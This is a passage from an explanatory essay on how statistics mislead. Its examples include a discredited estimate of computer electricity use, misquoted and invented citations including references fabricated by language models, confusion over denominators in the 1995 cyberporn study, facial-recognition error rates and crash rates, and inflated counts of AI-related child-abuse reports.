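As the numbers spread, Mills's name often disappeared. EPRI's magazine printed the 13% in its Winter 2000 issue as an unattributed estimate, and in June 2000 USA Today reported that computers used about 13% of the nation's power "according to EPRI". It isn't clear whether the newspaper took the figure from the magazine, because an issue dated "Winter 2000" could have appeared before or after June. In spring 2001 *Mechanical Engineering* magazine and the technology site ZDNet both credited similar figures to the US Energy Information Administration. The head of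 that agency, Jay Hakes, had testified at the same hearing as Mills that Mills's estimate was substantially too high.

The forecast also changed, from half of all electricity within a decade to 50% by 2020 in EPRI's magazine and 25% by 2020 in USA Today. Some writers also created a trend by comparing the new number with an older one. Salomon Smith Barney told investors that personal computers had used about 3% of US electricity in 1995 and that, by Mills's estimate, Internet and related equipment used 13% in 1999. Most of that apparent growth came from switching to Mills's estimate, which overstated electricity use fourfold and included more kinds of equipment.

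USA Today printed a correction in October 2000, giving 3%. But in May 2002, Newsweek still published a figure of 15% for making and running computers.

### A check that needed no measurements

A reader could have rejected the forecast without knowing how much electricity a router uses. Suppose the United States used 100 units of electricity in 1999, with 13 going to computers, as Mills believed, and 87 to everything else. The official forecast at the time implied a total of about 117 units in 2010. If half of that went to computers, only 58.5 units would be left for everything else, about a third less than in 1999, while the number of households grew by 12% and industrial output by 32%.

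Mills expected total demand to grow faster, by 3% to 4% a year. At 3.5%, the total would reach 146 units, and half of that is 73. Everything else would still have to shrink by 16%, and computers would have to use more than five times as much as in 1999. Mills didn't argue that computers would save electricity elsewhere, and Koomey and colleagues note that the necessary savings were larger than most enthusiasts for such technology would have found plausible.

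National sales figures supported the same conclusion. According to Hakes's testimony, retail electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year after that, as Internet use was growing rapidly. Koomey conceded that settling the matter would take several more years of such data. In 2010, data centres used about 2% of US electricity, according to *Jonathan Koomey*, a Trellis profile of the researcher. That figure excludes PCs in homes and offices, so it isn't a direct test, but those PCs could not have accounted for the other 48 percentage points needed to reach half. In *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, Koomey complains that Mills later repeated some of the same claims.

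### How often writers misquote their sources

Koomey's examples are figures that went badly wrong, so they can't show how common such errors are. Medical researchers have come closer to measuring this by taking published papers, looking up the sources they cite, and judging whether each source supports the statement attached to it. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. One team found statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, citing works that never mentioned the condition.

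*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and found errors in 25.4% of quotations, with major errors in 11.9%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found errors in 16.9%, with major errors in 8.0%.

Most of the apparent improvement in authors' accuracy comes from a change of denominator. Papers often quote the same reference more than once, about 1.56 times on average. Many of the original studies reported only how many references they had checked, so dividing the errors by that number made the rate too high. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* had already reported about 24 errors per 100 references but an error rate of only 14.5% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to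 the 28 studies from 2015, the old 25.4% fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s.

The adjustment may be too large, because the 24 studies that did not need it had an average error rate of 21.5%. The results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The researchers checked all kinds of medical claims, so the rate for statistics in newspapers or policy reports could be quite different.

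Even a modest error rate adds up along a chain of citations. If five writers in a row each have an 8% chance of seriously misrepresenting the document before theirs, and none of them goes back to the original, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. This assumes the errors are independent. A writer who wants a dramatic number may be more likely to make a mistake that enlarges it.

### The Woozle effect

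In A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Pooh and Piglet follow the tracks of an imaginary animal called a Woozle around a clump of trees. The tracks keep multiplying until Christopher Robin explains that they have been following their own footprints. In 1979 Beverly Houghton used the name "Woozle effect" for claims about domestic violence that seemed well supported only because many people had repeated them. The sociologist Richard Gelles then described how this had happened to his own research. He had published findings from a small sample, a colleague cited them without the qualifications, and other writers cited both publications as if they were separate evidence. A Woozle can stay the same while its apparent support grows, unlike a mutant statistic, which changes in size or meaning.

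The effect can also make a danger look small. In 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had found that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic painkillers. Writers increasingly cited the letter as evidence that addiction was also rare among patients who took such drugs at home, whom Porter and Jick had not studied. Time magazine called it a "landmark study". By 2017 the letter had 608 citations, with a sizable increase after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. OxyContin's manufacturer also cited it.

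*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps this process for one medical claim. Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease, and many specialists believed that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, built up in patients' muscle fibres and damaged them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim, along with the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

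Of the ten most important papers with original data, four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six contradicted or weakened it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, though a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data. Hostility to a rival laboratory can't fully explain this, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones.

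Greenberg found several ways in which the papers strengthened the claim without new evidence:

- Authors cited reviews that contained no data of their own. Greenberg counted "citation paths", the routes a reader could follow from one supportive paper to another, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group.
- Some authors reversed a finding. One study found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.
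- A hypothesis became a fact. An early paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later one cited it for the statement that they come before other damage.

Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The larger increase mostly reflects how quickly paths multiply in a citation network. If a new paper cites a review from which a thousand paths already lead, it adds about a thousand more.

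Greenberg's study covers one claim about β amyloid that he chose himself, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere. It also doesn't prove that the claim was false. When he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the equivalent contrary evidence, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the popular ones. On that evidence, specialists should have considered the question open.

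### References to papers that do not exist

In all of these cases, a reader who followed the references far enough would have reached a real document. Language models have made it easier to cite documents that don't exist, because they can produce a plausible author, title and journal for a paper that nobody wrote. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the sources in a US government report on children's health did not appear to exist. Later that year the consultancy Deloitte refunded an Australian government department part of its fee for a report after an academic, Chris Rudge, noticed invented references in it. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. Someone who quotes such a report can name a government as the source, just as USA Today could name EPRI.

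Tests of the models give wildly different rates:

| Test, all from 2026 | Models | Lowest rate of invented references | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 13 | 14.2% | 94.9% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | 10 | 11.4% | 56.8% |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | 26 | 10.2% | 98.4% |

The rates depend on the model, the subject and how responses are counted. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. If a model declines half of its prompts and invents a reference in 10% of all responses, then 20% of the responses that give a reference contain an invented one. A model should decline when it has no reliable reference, so both rates are worth reporting.

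These tests don't measure what people publish, because some authors check their references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for invented ones, searching for each title in scholarly databases. Some real titles fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a large archive of biomedical journal articles and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science and law preprints. They estimate 146,932 invented references across four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

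The method can't identify which individual references are fake, but the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of a language model. Most of the affected papers had only a few fake references among many real ones. Reviewers and editors rarely removed them. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, about 85% of the fake references were still in the published version.

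AI researchers make the same mistake. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The paper calls this a more than tenfold increase, but the two percentages give about ninefold. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were completely fabricated, and the rest each had several wrong details.

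Misquotation of real papers is still a much bigger problem than invented references. Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8.0% of medical quotations, about 30 times the 0.27% of biomedical references that Zhao and colleagues classed as invented. The comparison is rough, because one rate is for quotations and the other for references, and Zhao and colleagues think theirs is too low. Invented references are also easier to catch, since a search for the title can expose one in seconds, while catching a misquotation requires reading the source.

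Invented references can look authoritative. When Zhao and colleagues could match the supposed authors to real scientists, those scientists had published 68.8% more papers than those credited on comparable real references. So far, few of these fakes seem to be turning into Woozles, at least through repetition by models. In the biomedical test, models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature and usually made up new ones. The audit by Zhao and colleagues could easily miss fakes that did spread, though, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

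## How the wrong denominator misleads

A figure from a real count, copied correctly, can still mislead people who apply it to the wrong total. Readers tend to focus on the cases and forget the total, a habit psychologists call denominator neglect. The 83.5% from the 1995 "cyberporn" study is a good example, because the study also contained the numbers needed to put that figure in proportion.

### One corner of the Internet

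Marty Rimm did the research as an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University and published it in the Georgetown Law Journal as *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway*. The paper drew on two separate datasets.

The larger one came from 101 adult bulletin boards, private computers that customers dialled into by telephone, usually after paying and proving their age. Most were not connected to the Internet. Rimm's team gathered 917,410 listings from the boards. They mainly analysed the board owners' descriptions, and looked at about 10,000 images to check that the descriptions were accurate.

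The smaller collection came from Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups reached through the Internet. Declan McCullagh, in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, describes how Vanderbilt University professors Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak traced the 83.5% to this part of the study. Of 32 groups that carried pictures, Rimm had classed 17 as pornographic. Those 17 contained 4,206 picture posts, which was 83.5% of the about 5,000 posts in all 32 groups.

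A rate from a selected group applies to the whole only after weighting:

*rate in the whole = (selected group's share of the whole × its rate) + (everyone else's share × their rate)*

According to Rimm's study, pornographic pictures made up about 3% of all Usenet messages. If 83.5% of the posts in picture groups were pornographic and the other groups contained no pornographic pictures, as Rimm's figures roughly imply, then the picture groups carried about 3.6% of all messages (3% ÷ 83.5%). Applying the 83.5% figure to all of Usenet assumes that groups about subjects such as cookery and programming languages had about the same proportion of pornographic posts as the picture groups.

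Senator Charles Grassley went further in *Cyberporn*, a speech to the US Senate on 26 June (Grassley, 1995). He said that the university had surveyed 900,000 images and that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic". He then repeated the percentage as a share of the 900,000 images and added that "these are all on the Internet". He had applied the percentage from a small Usenet sample to the bulletin boards' total. That percentage doesn't make sense even for the boards, because they sold pornography and it would mean that about 150,000 of their items were something else.

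The mistake was easy to make. Time magazine had just published a cover story on the study, in which Philip Elmer-DeWitt gave the 917,410 items in one sentence and the 83.5% in the next. On the day of Grassley's speech, Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, posted a message asking who but the best-informed readers would realise that the 917,410 items were not on Usenet. He reprints the message in *JournoPorn* (1995). Elmer-DeWitt had written a sentence explaining the difference, but it was cut. He told AP (*Internet Porn Survey Debated*, 1995) that he had to cut 50 lines, and that this was "one of the most clunky sentences in the story".

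Further down, Time's *Online Erotica* reported that pornographic pictures made up only about 3% of Usenet messages. Grassley had the whole article printed in the Congressional Record after his speech, so the Record contains both his claim and a figure that contradicts it.

### The critics' own denominator

Time also reported that Usenet made up 11.5% of Internet traffic. Critics multiplied the two percentages and got 0.35%. In *CMU's Cyberporn Study*, Sowa writes that Hoffman and Novak found in a study of their own that such material was "less than one-half of one percent of all traffic", but two of Rimm's numbers are enough to produce that result.

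The multiplication is also flawed because the 3% is a share of messages, while the 11.5% is a share of traffic, and a picture takes up far more of the network's capacity than a few lines of text. Rimm reported that the groups with pornographic pictures accounted for 22% of Usenet when he measured it in bytes. Multiplying 22% by 11.5% gives a better estimate of 2.5% of Internet traffic, which is about seven times the critics' figure and about one thirty-third of Grassley's. In *Talking Back to Time*, Rosenberg (1995) was sympathetic to the critics but found Rimm's reasoning on this point persuasive.

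| What Rimm divided by | Share that was pornographic |
|---|---|
| Posts in 32 Usenet picture groups | 83.5% |
| The 40 groups that people at one university opened most | 32.5% (13 groups) |
| All Usenet messages | about 3% |
| All groups available at that university | 2.9% (104 of about 3,600) |
| Internet traffic in bytes | about 2.5% |
| Websites examined | 0.08% (9 of 11,576) |

The second row shows that the low figures are not the whole truth. Pornographic groups were a small part of what Usenet offered, but students and staff opened them a lot. A parent in 1995 mostly wanted to know how likely a child was to come across this material. Answering that would require a denominator such as the hours that children spent online, which nobody had. Godwin told AP that the network produced good information about how much people posted but none about "who's downloading what, who's reading what".

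### What the 83.5% did

Hoffman blamed Time directly for Grassley's remark, saying that the cover story had given the study credibility it didn't deserve. Elmer-DeWitt replied that the magazine couldn't be held accountable for how a senator described the study, but he agreed that Time should have reported the doubts about it. Hoffman and Godwin had both raised doubts before publication, though neither had been able to read the study because Time, Rimm and the journal had agreed to keep it secret until the story came out. Law students edit most American law journals, including this one, and no expert on computer networks had reviewed the paper.

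The Senate approved Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act, which restricted "indecent" material online, by 84 votes to 16 before Time's story on the study appeared. Sowa therefore probably overstates the study's influence in calling it the cornerstone of Exon's case, though campaigners may have passed Rimm's numbers around privately before then. According to Time, a friend had downloaded the folder of pictures that Exon showed his colleagues. Grassley used Rimm's numbers to promote his own, separate bill, and 21stC's *Cyberporn study* reports that he dropped Rimm from the witness list for a hearing after Carnegie Mellon announced an investigation. The Supreme Court later struck down the indecency provisions of Exon's law.

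Even people correcting the mistake got the denominator wrong. The article in 21stC, a Columbia University magazine, said Rimm had found that more than 80% of the images on adult bulletin boards were pornographic and had then extended this figure to the Internet. This reversed Grassley's mix-up by wrongly applying the percentage to the boards.

Elmer-DeWitt (2015), in *Finding Marty Rimm*, calls the cover story "the worst—by far" of the thousands he wrote. He says he sensed the problem with the report while writing but did nothing about it because he was too inexperienced, too ambitious and too afraid of losing the cover.

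### Two error rates for the same camera

One of the figures circulated in the cyberporn affair was false. In the British debate over live facial recognition, both sides have usually quoted correct figures, even though those figures have differed by a factor of about a thousand.

Police set up cameras in a public place, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people they are looking for. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the system alerts an officer. An alert for someone who isn't the person on the list is a false positive, and there are two common ways to turn false positives into a rate:

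*false positive rate = false alerts ÷ people who are not on the watchlist*

*false discovery rate = false alerts ÷ all alerts*

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are wanted. The system detects 80% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 16 correct alerts and about 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,980). The police can say the system is wrong about one innocent person in a thousand, and a campaigner can say 86% of its alerts are wrong (100 of 116).

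The false discovery rate is high because so few people in the crowd are wanted. If 200 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same system would produce 160 correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, so only 38% of alerts would be wrong. The rate would fall because the base rate, the share of people in the crowd who are wanted, had gone up tenfold, not because the software was any better.

The early British trials looked much like the example. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts (93%) that South Wales Police received were false. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reported on six trials by the Metropolitan Police (the Met) in London. They could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct, and newspapers announced that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. The Met answered that its error rate was one in a thousand, a figure it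 got by dividing by every face the cameras had scanned. Strictly, the denominator of the false positive rate should exclude wanted people, but they are so few that including them hardly changes the rate.

When the Met began using the system operationally in 2020, it scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight alerts, one of them correct, according to *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. The seven wrong alerts were 87.5% of all alerts but only 0.08% of faces scanned.

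Both rates have since fallen a long way. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Met's figures for the year to September 2025 as 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, or 0.0003% of faces. SW Londoner reports from the force's deployment records that the false share of alerts dropped from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, a decrease of 99.36%. The 2020 figure is the same as the one from Oxford Circus, so the baseline for this precise percentage may be as few as eight alerts, though the improvement is too large for that to matter much. In a later Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner cited 12 false alerts in more than three million faces "last year", apparently for a different twelve months.

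| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of faces wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 86% |
| Met, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.56% |
| Rail police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The last row comes from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance and called the results laughable. The British Transport Police had the same false positive rate as the Met, as far as anyone can tell from a single error, but their only alert was wrong. A percentage of one alert means very little, and the absence of correct alerts is more informative. If the Met's cameras wrongly flag 10 people a year and these are about 0.56% of alerts,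 the Met gets roughly one alert for every 1,700 faces. At that rate, the British Transport Police would have had nearly 200 alerts. Either very few people on their watchlist used those stations or the system missed the ones who did.

Neither error rate shows which it was, because neither includes the wanted people who walk past undetected. Counting them in ordinary use is close to impossible, since the police would have to know who they were. The Met says it never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts further and make both published rates look better, but the system would also miss more of the people the police are looking for.

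### Who gets flagged, and what happens next

Because there are so few false alerts, people now argue about figures with other denominators. Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 were for black people. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, while the Met said the sample was very small and any imbalances were not statistically significant.

Whether 8 out of 10 is surprising depends on what share of the innocent people who walked past were black. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were black. If the crowds had the same make-up and every innocent person was equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance of eight or more out of 10 would be about four in a million. If 40% of the people scanned were black, it would be about 1%, and if half were, about 5%. On this simple test, the Met's claim holds only if about half of the people its cameras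 scanned were black. Police choose where to put the cameras, so the share could be well above London's average, but no one can judge this unless the force publishes an estimate. A sample of ten can still be strong evidence when the imbalance is this large.

Big Brother Watch (2025) offers a newer statistic, objecting that most of the people flagged "were not wanted" for arrest. The denominator is still alerts, but an alert now counts as a failure if the person wasn't wanted for arrest. The watchlists also include people such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. If an officer stops one of them, finds that he is complying, and lets him go, the alert is counted as a failure even though it was correct. Whether police should use cameras to check on such people is a fair question, but the answer doesn't depend on the software's accuracy.

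The Met stresses that no false alert led to an arrest. It says officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. But arrest is a narrow measure of harm. In February 2024, before the year these figures cover, officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge because of a false match. SW Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he showed them several identity documents. He later joined Big Brother Watch in the legal challenge that the Met won.

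### Miles that aren't alike

Dividing car crashes by miles driven accounts for how far cars are driven but treats every mile as equally risky. A mile on a motorway carries less risk than a mile through a city centre, so two fleets can have different crash rates just because they drive in different places.

Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on city streets. The average driver does 30% of their miles on motorways, and so has 2.4 crashes per million miles. A company sells a driver-assistance system that makes no difference to safety, and its customers use it mostly on long motorway trips, which make up 90% of the miles driven with it on. Their rate with the system on is 1.2 crashes per million miles. The company can truthfully advertise half the average crash rate, although the difference comes entirely from where its customers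 use the system.

The remedy is to compare the crashes that happened with the number that ordinary drivers would have had on the same roads:

*expected crashes = miles on each type of road × the ordinary crash rate on that type, added up*

*adjusted ratio = actual crashes ÷ expected crashes*

Over 10 million miles, the customers would have 12 crashes. Ordinary drivers would be expected to have nine on the 9 million motorway miles and three on the 1 million city miles, also 12 in total. The ratio is 1, so the advantage disappears.

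Tesla has published unadjusted crash comparisons for years. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported about one crash for every 7 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in use, against a US average of about one for every 700,000 miles. Tesla also reported about one crash for every 1.3 million miles when its customers drove without Autopilot. Even with the system off, the cars drove nearly twice as many miles per crash as the national average, so that part of the tenfold gap has nothing to do with Autopilot.

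Several other things could explain the difference. Tesla counted a crash only if an airbag or another restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, went off, while the national figure came from police reports, which include many milder collisions. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old, and newer cars have better brakes and more automatic safety features. Tesla owners also differ from the average driver in age and income.

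Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off removes most of these problems, because the cars and the definition of a crash are the same. But the roads still differ, since drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted an earlier set of Tesla's figures for this by estimating how much of the driving with and without Autopilot was on each type of road. Most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. He also tried to allow for the age of the drivers, which weakened the case for Autopilot further.

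Tesla had not released the detailed mileage, so Goodall had to take his estimates of road use and driver age from other sources. His result therefore shows how fragile the advantage was but does not measure Autopilot's true effect. Even a perfect adjustment for road type would not account for drivers who switch the system off in bad weather or complicated traffic, as they can, so that the hardest miles on every type of road count as miles without Autopilot.

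Driverless taxis have no one in the driver's seat to take over on difficult stretches, which makes them easier to compare with human drivers. In 2025 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. They compared Waymo's record with that of human drivers on streets in the same areas, excluding motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most. They compared airbag crashes with airbag crashes and injuries with injuries. They also counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A collision between two cars is one crash in the national statistics but involves two drivers, so comparing a company's crashed cars with the public's crashes would make the company look about twice as bad as it should.

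The researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would have expected from human drivers. This is much better evidence than Tesla's quarterly figures, and it's hard to think of a fault in the denominator that could explain so large a gap. But the researchers worked for Waymo, the company they were assessing. Human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, so the comparison for all injuries relies on an estimate of how many went unreported, and too high an estimate would overstate Waymo's advantage. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, but there were few of them. The researchers could conclude almost nothing about deaths, because at the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles.

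People also disagree about which human drivers to compare the taxis with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Some critics would prefer a sober, attentive driver in a modern car, who would be harder to beat. The right choice depends on which drivers the taxis replace. The average is the fair comparison if Waymo's passengers would otherwise have ridden with average drivers, but a careful driver deciding whether to leave a new car at home needs the stricter one.

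### Choosing a denominator for the decision

The same approach works for the other cases. Someone who passes a police camera on the way to work wants to know how often it flags innocent people, and should think in terms of a year rather than a single scan. At the 0.1% rate of the early trials, 500 passes a year would give a 39% chance of at least one false alert. At the Met's recent rate, the chance would be about 0.15%. (Both figures assume that each pass is an independent chance. In practice, someone who looks like a person on the watchlist may be flagged again and again while most people never are.)

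An officer who has just received an alert needs the false discovery rate instead. If 86% of alerts are wrong, the person flagged is probably innocent, and the officer should start with a polite question. If 0.56% are wrong, the alert is good evidence, but the officer might trust it too much, as may have happened in Thompson's case.

Anyone deciding whether to use the cameras needs both rates, because one can change without the other. If the Met extended its scanning to quiet places where hardly anyone on the watchlist goes, its false positive rate could stay at 0.0003% while the share of wrong alerts rose towards the rail police's 100%. The public wouldn't see that rise if the Met published only its false positive rate. But the share of wrong alerts, published alone, would make a camera that bothered one person in half a million seem very harmful.

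Sometimes a decision needs a denominator that isn't about errors, such as money spent. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the rail police had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The false positive rate was about 0.0002%, which is excellent, but arrests per pound matters more to a police force with a limited budget, and that figure was zero.

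## How counts of reports are mistaken for counts of harm

A rate can also be misleading because of its numerator. Organisations that publish national figures on abuse, fraud or accidents usually count the reports they receive, not the events themselves. The number of reports can change because companies look harder for cases, a new law requires them to report, or someone redesigns the reporting form.

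### From incidents to reports

The number of reports in a category depends on five things:

*reports = (incidents × share detected × share of those reported × share of those put in the category) + false positives*

A false positive here is any report that doesn't belong in the category, whether because nothing happened or because something different happened.

Suppose criminals in a country use cloned voices in 1,000 telephone frauds a year, and banks report fraud to a regulator on a form with a box marked "AI". In the second year, the banks buy software that detects more cloned voices but also flags some ordinary calls. The regulator starts fining banks that fail to report fraud and reminds them to tick the box. In the third year, the criminals switch to a method that the software mostly misses.

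| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds with cloned voices | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share detected | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of those marked "AI" | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives | 10 | 300 | 25 |
| Reports marked "AI" | 60 | 600 | 100 |

Reports rose tenfold in the second year, although the number of frauds stayed the same. None of the three shares more than doubled, but their combined effect was to raise the number of correct reports from 50 to 300. The other 300 reports were false positives. In the third year, the number of frauds doubled, but reports fell by five-sixths. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that fraud rose in the second year and fell in the third.

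### 485,000 ticks in a box

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, a national system for reporting child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in 2023 and counted 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024.

In July 2025 the New York Times published a count of 485,000 "reports of AI-generated CSAM" for the first half of that year, in a story that The Star also ran as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and OpenAI 75,000, while Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had filed fewer than 30. This ranking might not reflect whose models produced the most material, because John Shehan, a senior NCMEC official,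 told the newspaper that the companies filing the most reports are typically the most active in looking for it.

The figure came from a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form, labelled "Generative AI", as Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC's documentation defined the box as marking a file the company believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also ticked it when a user typed a request for such material, when a user uploaded an existing image as part of a prompt, or when they found known images in data collected for training a model. They could explain which they meant in a free text box, but didn't have to. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, learned about the ambiguity while interviewing companies and NCMEC for an earlier study.

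The next day, The Times ran a correction, which Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes. The correction said that the 485,000 reports covered attempts to create material as well as AI-generated material. This was still wrong about most of the reports, and The Star's reprint kept the original sentence.

On 22 July two US senators introduced a bill on AI training data. The press release, Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), described the reports as "nearly half a million incidents of AI-related CSAM" and cited them as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. The bill would encourage AI developers to search their training data for known abuse material and report what they found. Most of the half a million reports came from Amazon, which was already doing this. If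 the bill succeeded, more companies would file such reports and the count would rise again. The press release also contained better evidence. Stanford researchers had found more than 3,000 likely examples of CSAM in a dataset used to train image generators.

By September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave a lower figure for the first half of 2025: 440,419 reports, compared with 6,835 in the first half of 2024. Shehan said that the page's statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". The 2025 figure was 64 times that of a year earlier, but about seven times that of the preceding six months. NCMEC had counted 67,000 reports in all of 2024, which leaves about 60,000 for the second half.

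### What Amazon had found

According to a January 2026 Bloomberg story, also published by The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Before training its models, the company had checked data gathered largely from the public web against a database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of known images of real victims. It had set the tool to accept loose matches so as not to miss anything, and this produced "a high percentage of false positives".

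Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She calculated that at least 78% of the reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated material. She blamed both NCMEC, which controlled the form and had known for at least a year that it was ambiguous, and Amazon, which could have cleared up the matter in a few sentences. Amazon's AI division had gone from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000, and she wondered whether NCMEC had ever called to ask why.

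NCMEC replied that it had begun rebuilding its reporting system, which would take several years and allow more detailed reports. But it said that companies decide what information to provide, and that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. It had learned about the false positives only the week before. This reply explains why NCMEC couldn't tell what the 380,000 reports were, but not why it released them as part of a total for AI without disclosing that it couldn't tell.

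Amazon gave the exact numbers in April, when it answered questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who now chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. (In 1995 he had applied Rimm's 83.5% to the whole Internet.) Its AI division had filed 1,098,047 reports in 2025, and human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of them (Amazon, 2026). The company retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. If the same proportion held for the first half of the year, only about 1,500 of the original 380,000 reports were correct, and those matched images already in the database.

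The false discovery rate was therefore 99.6%. But Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items, so the tool's false positive rate, the share of scanned items it wrongly flagged, was less than 0.06%. That is a sensible setting for cleaning training data, because a developer loses very little by discarding one harmless picture in every couple of thousand. Amazon's mistake was to send the matches to investigators without checking them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon now has people review matches before it reports them.

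### What was left

In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* divided the year's AI-related reports into categories for the first time. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* changed two of the figures.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.5 million | over 400,000 |
| From Amazon's AI division | 1.1 million | left out |
| Known material in other companies' training data | over 12,000 | over 12,000 |
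| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | over 7,000 | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Users altering existing material with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | about 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| Too little information to classify | over 133,000 | over 200,000 |

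The March categories other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000. The later version raises the number of unclassifiable reports, which closes most of this gap. The content of about half of the non-Amazon reports is therefore unknown.

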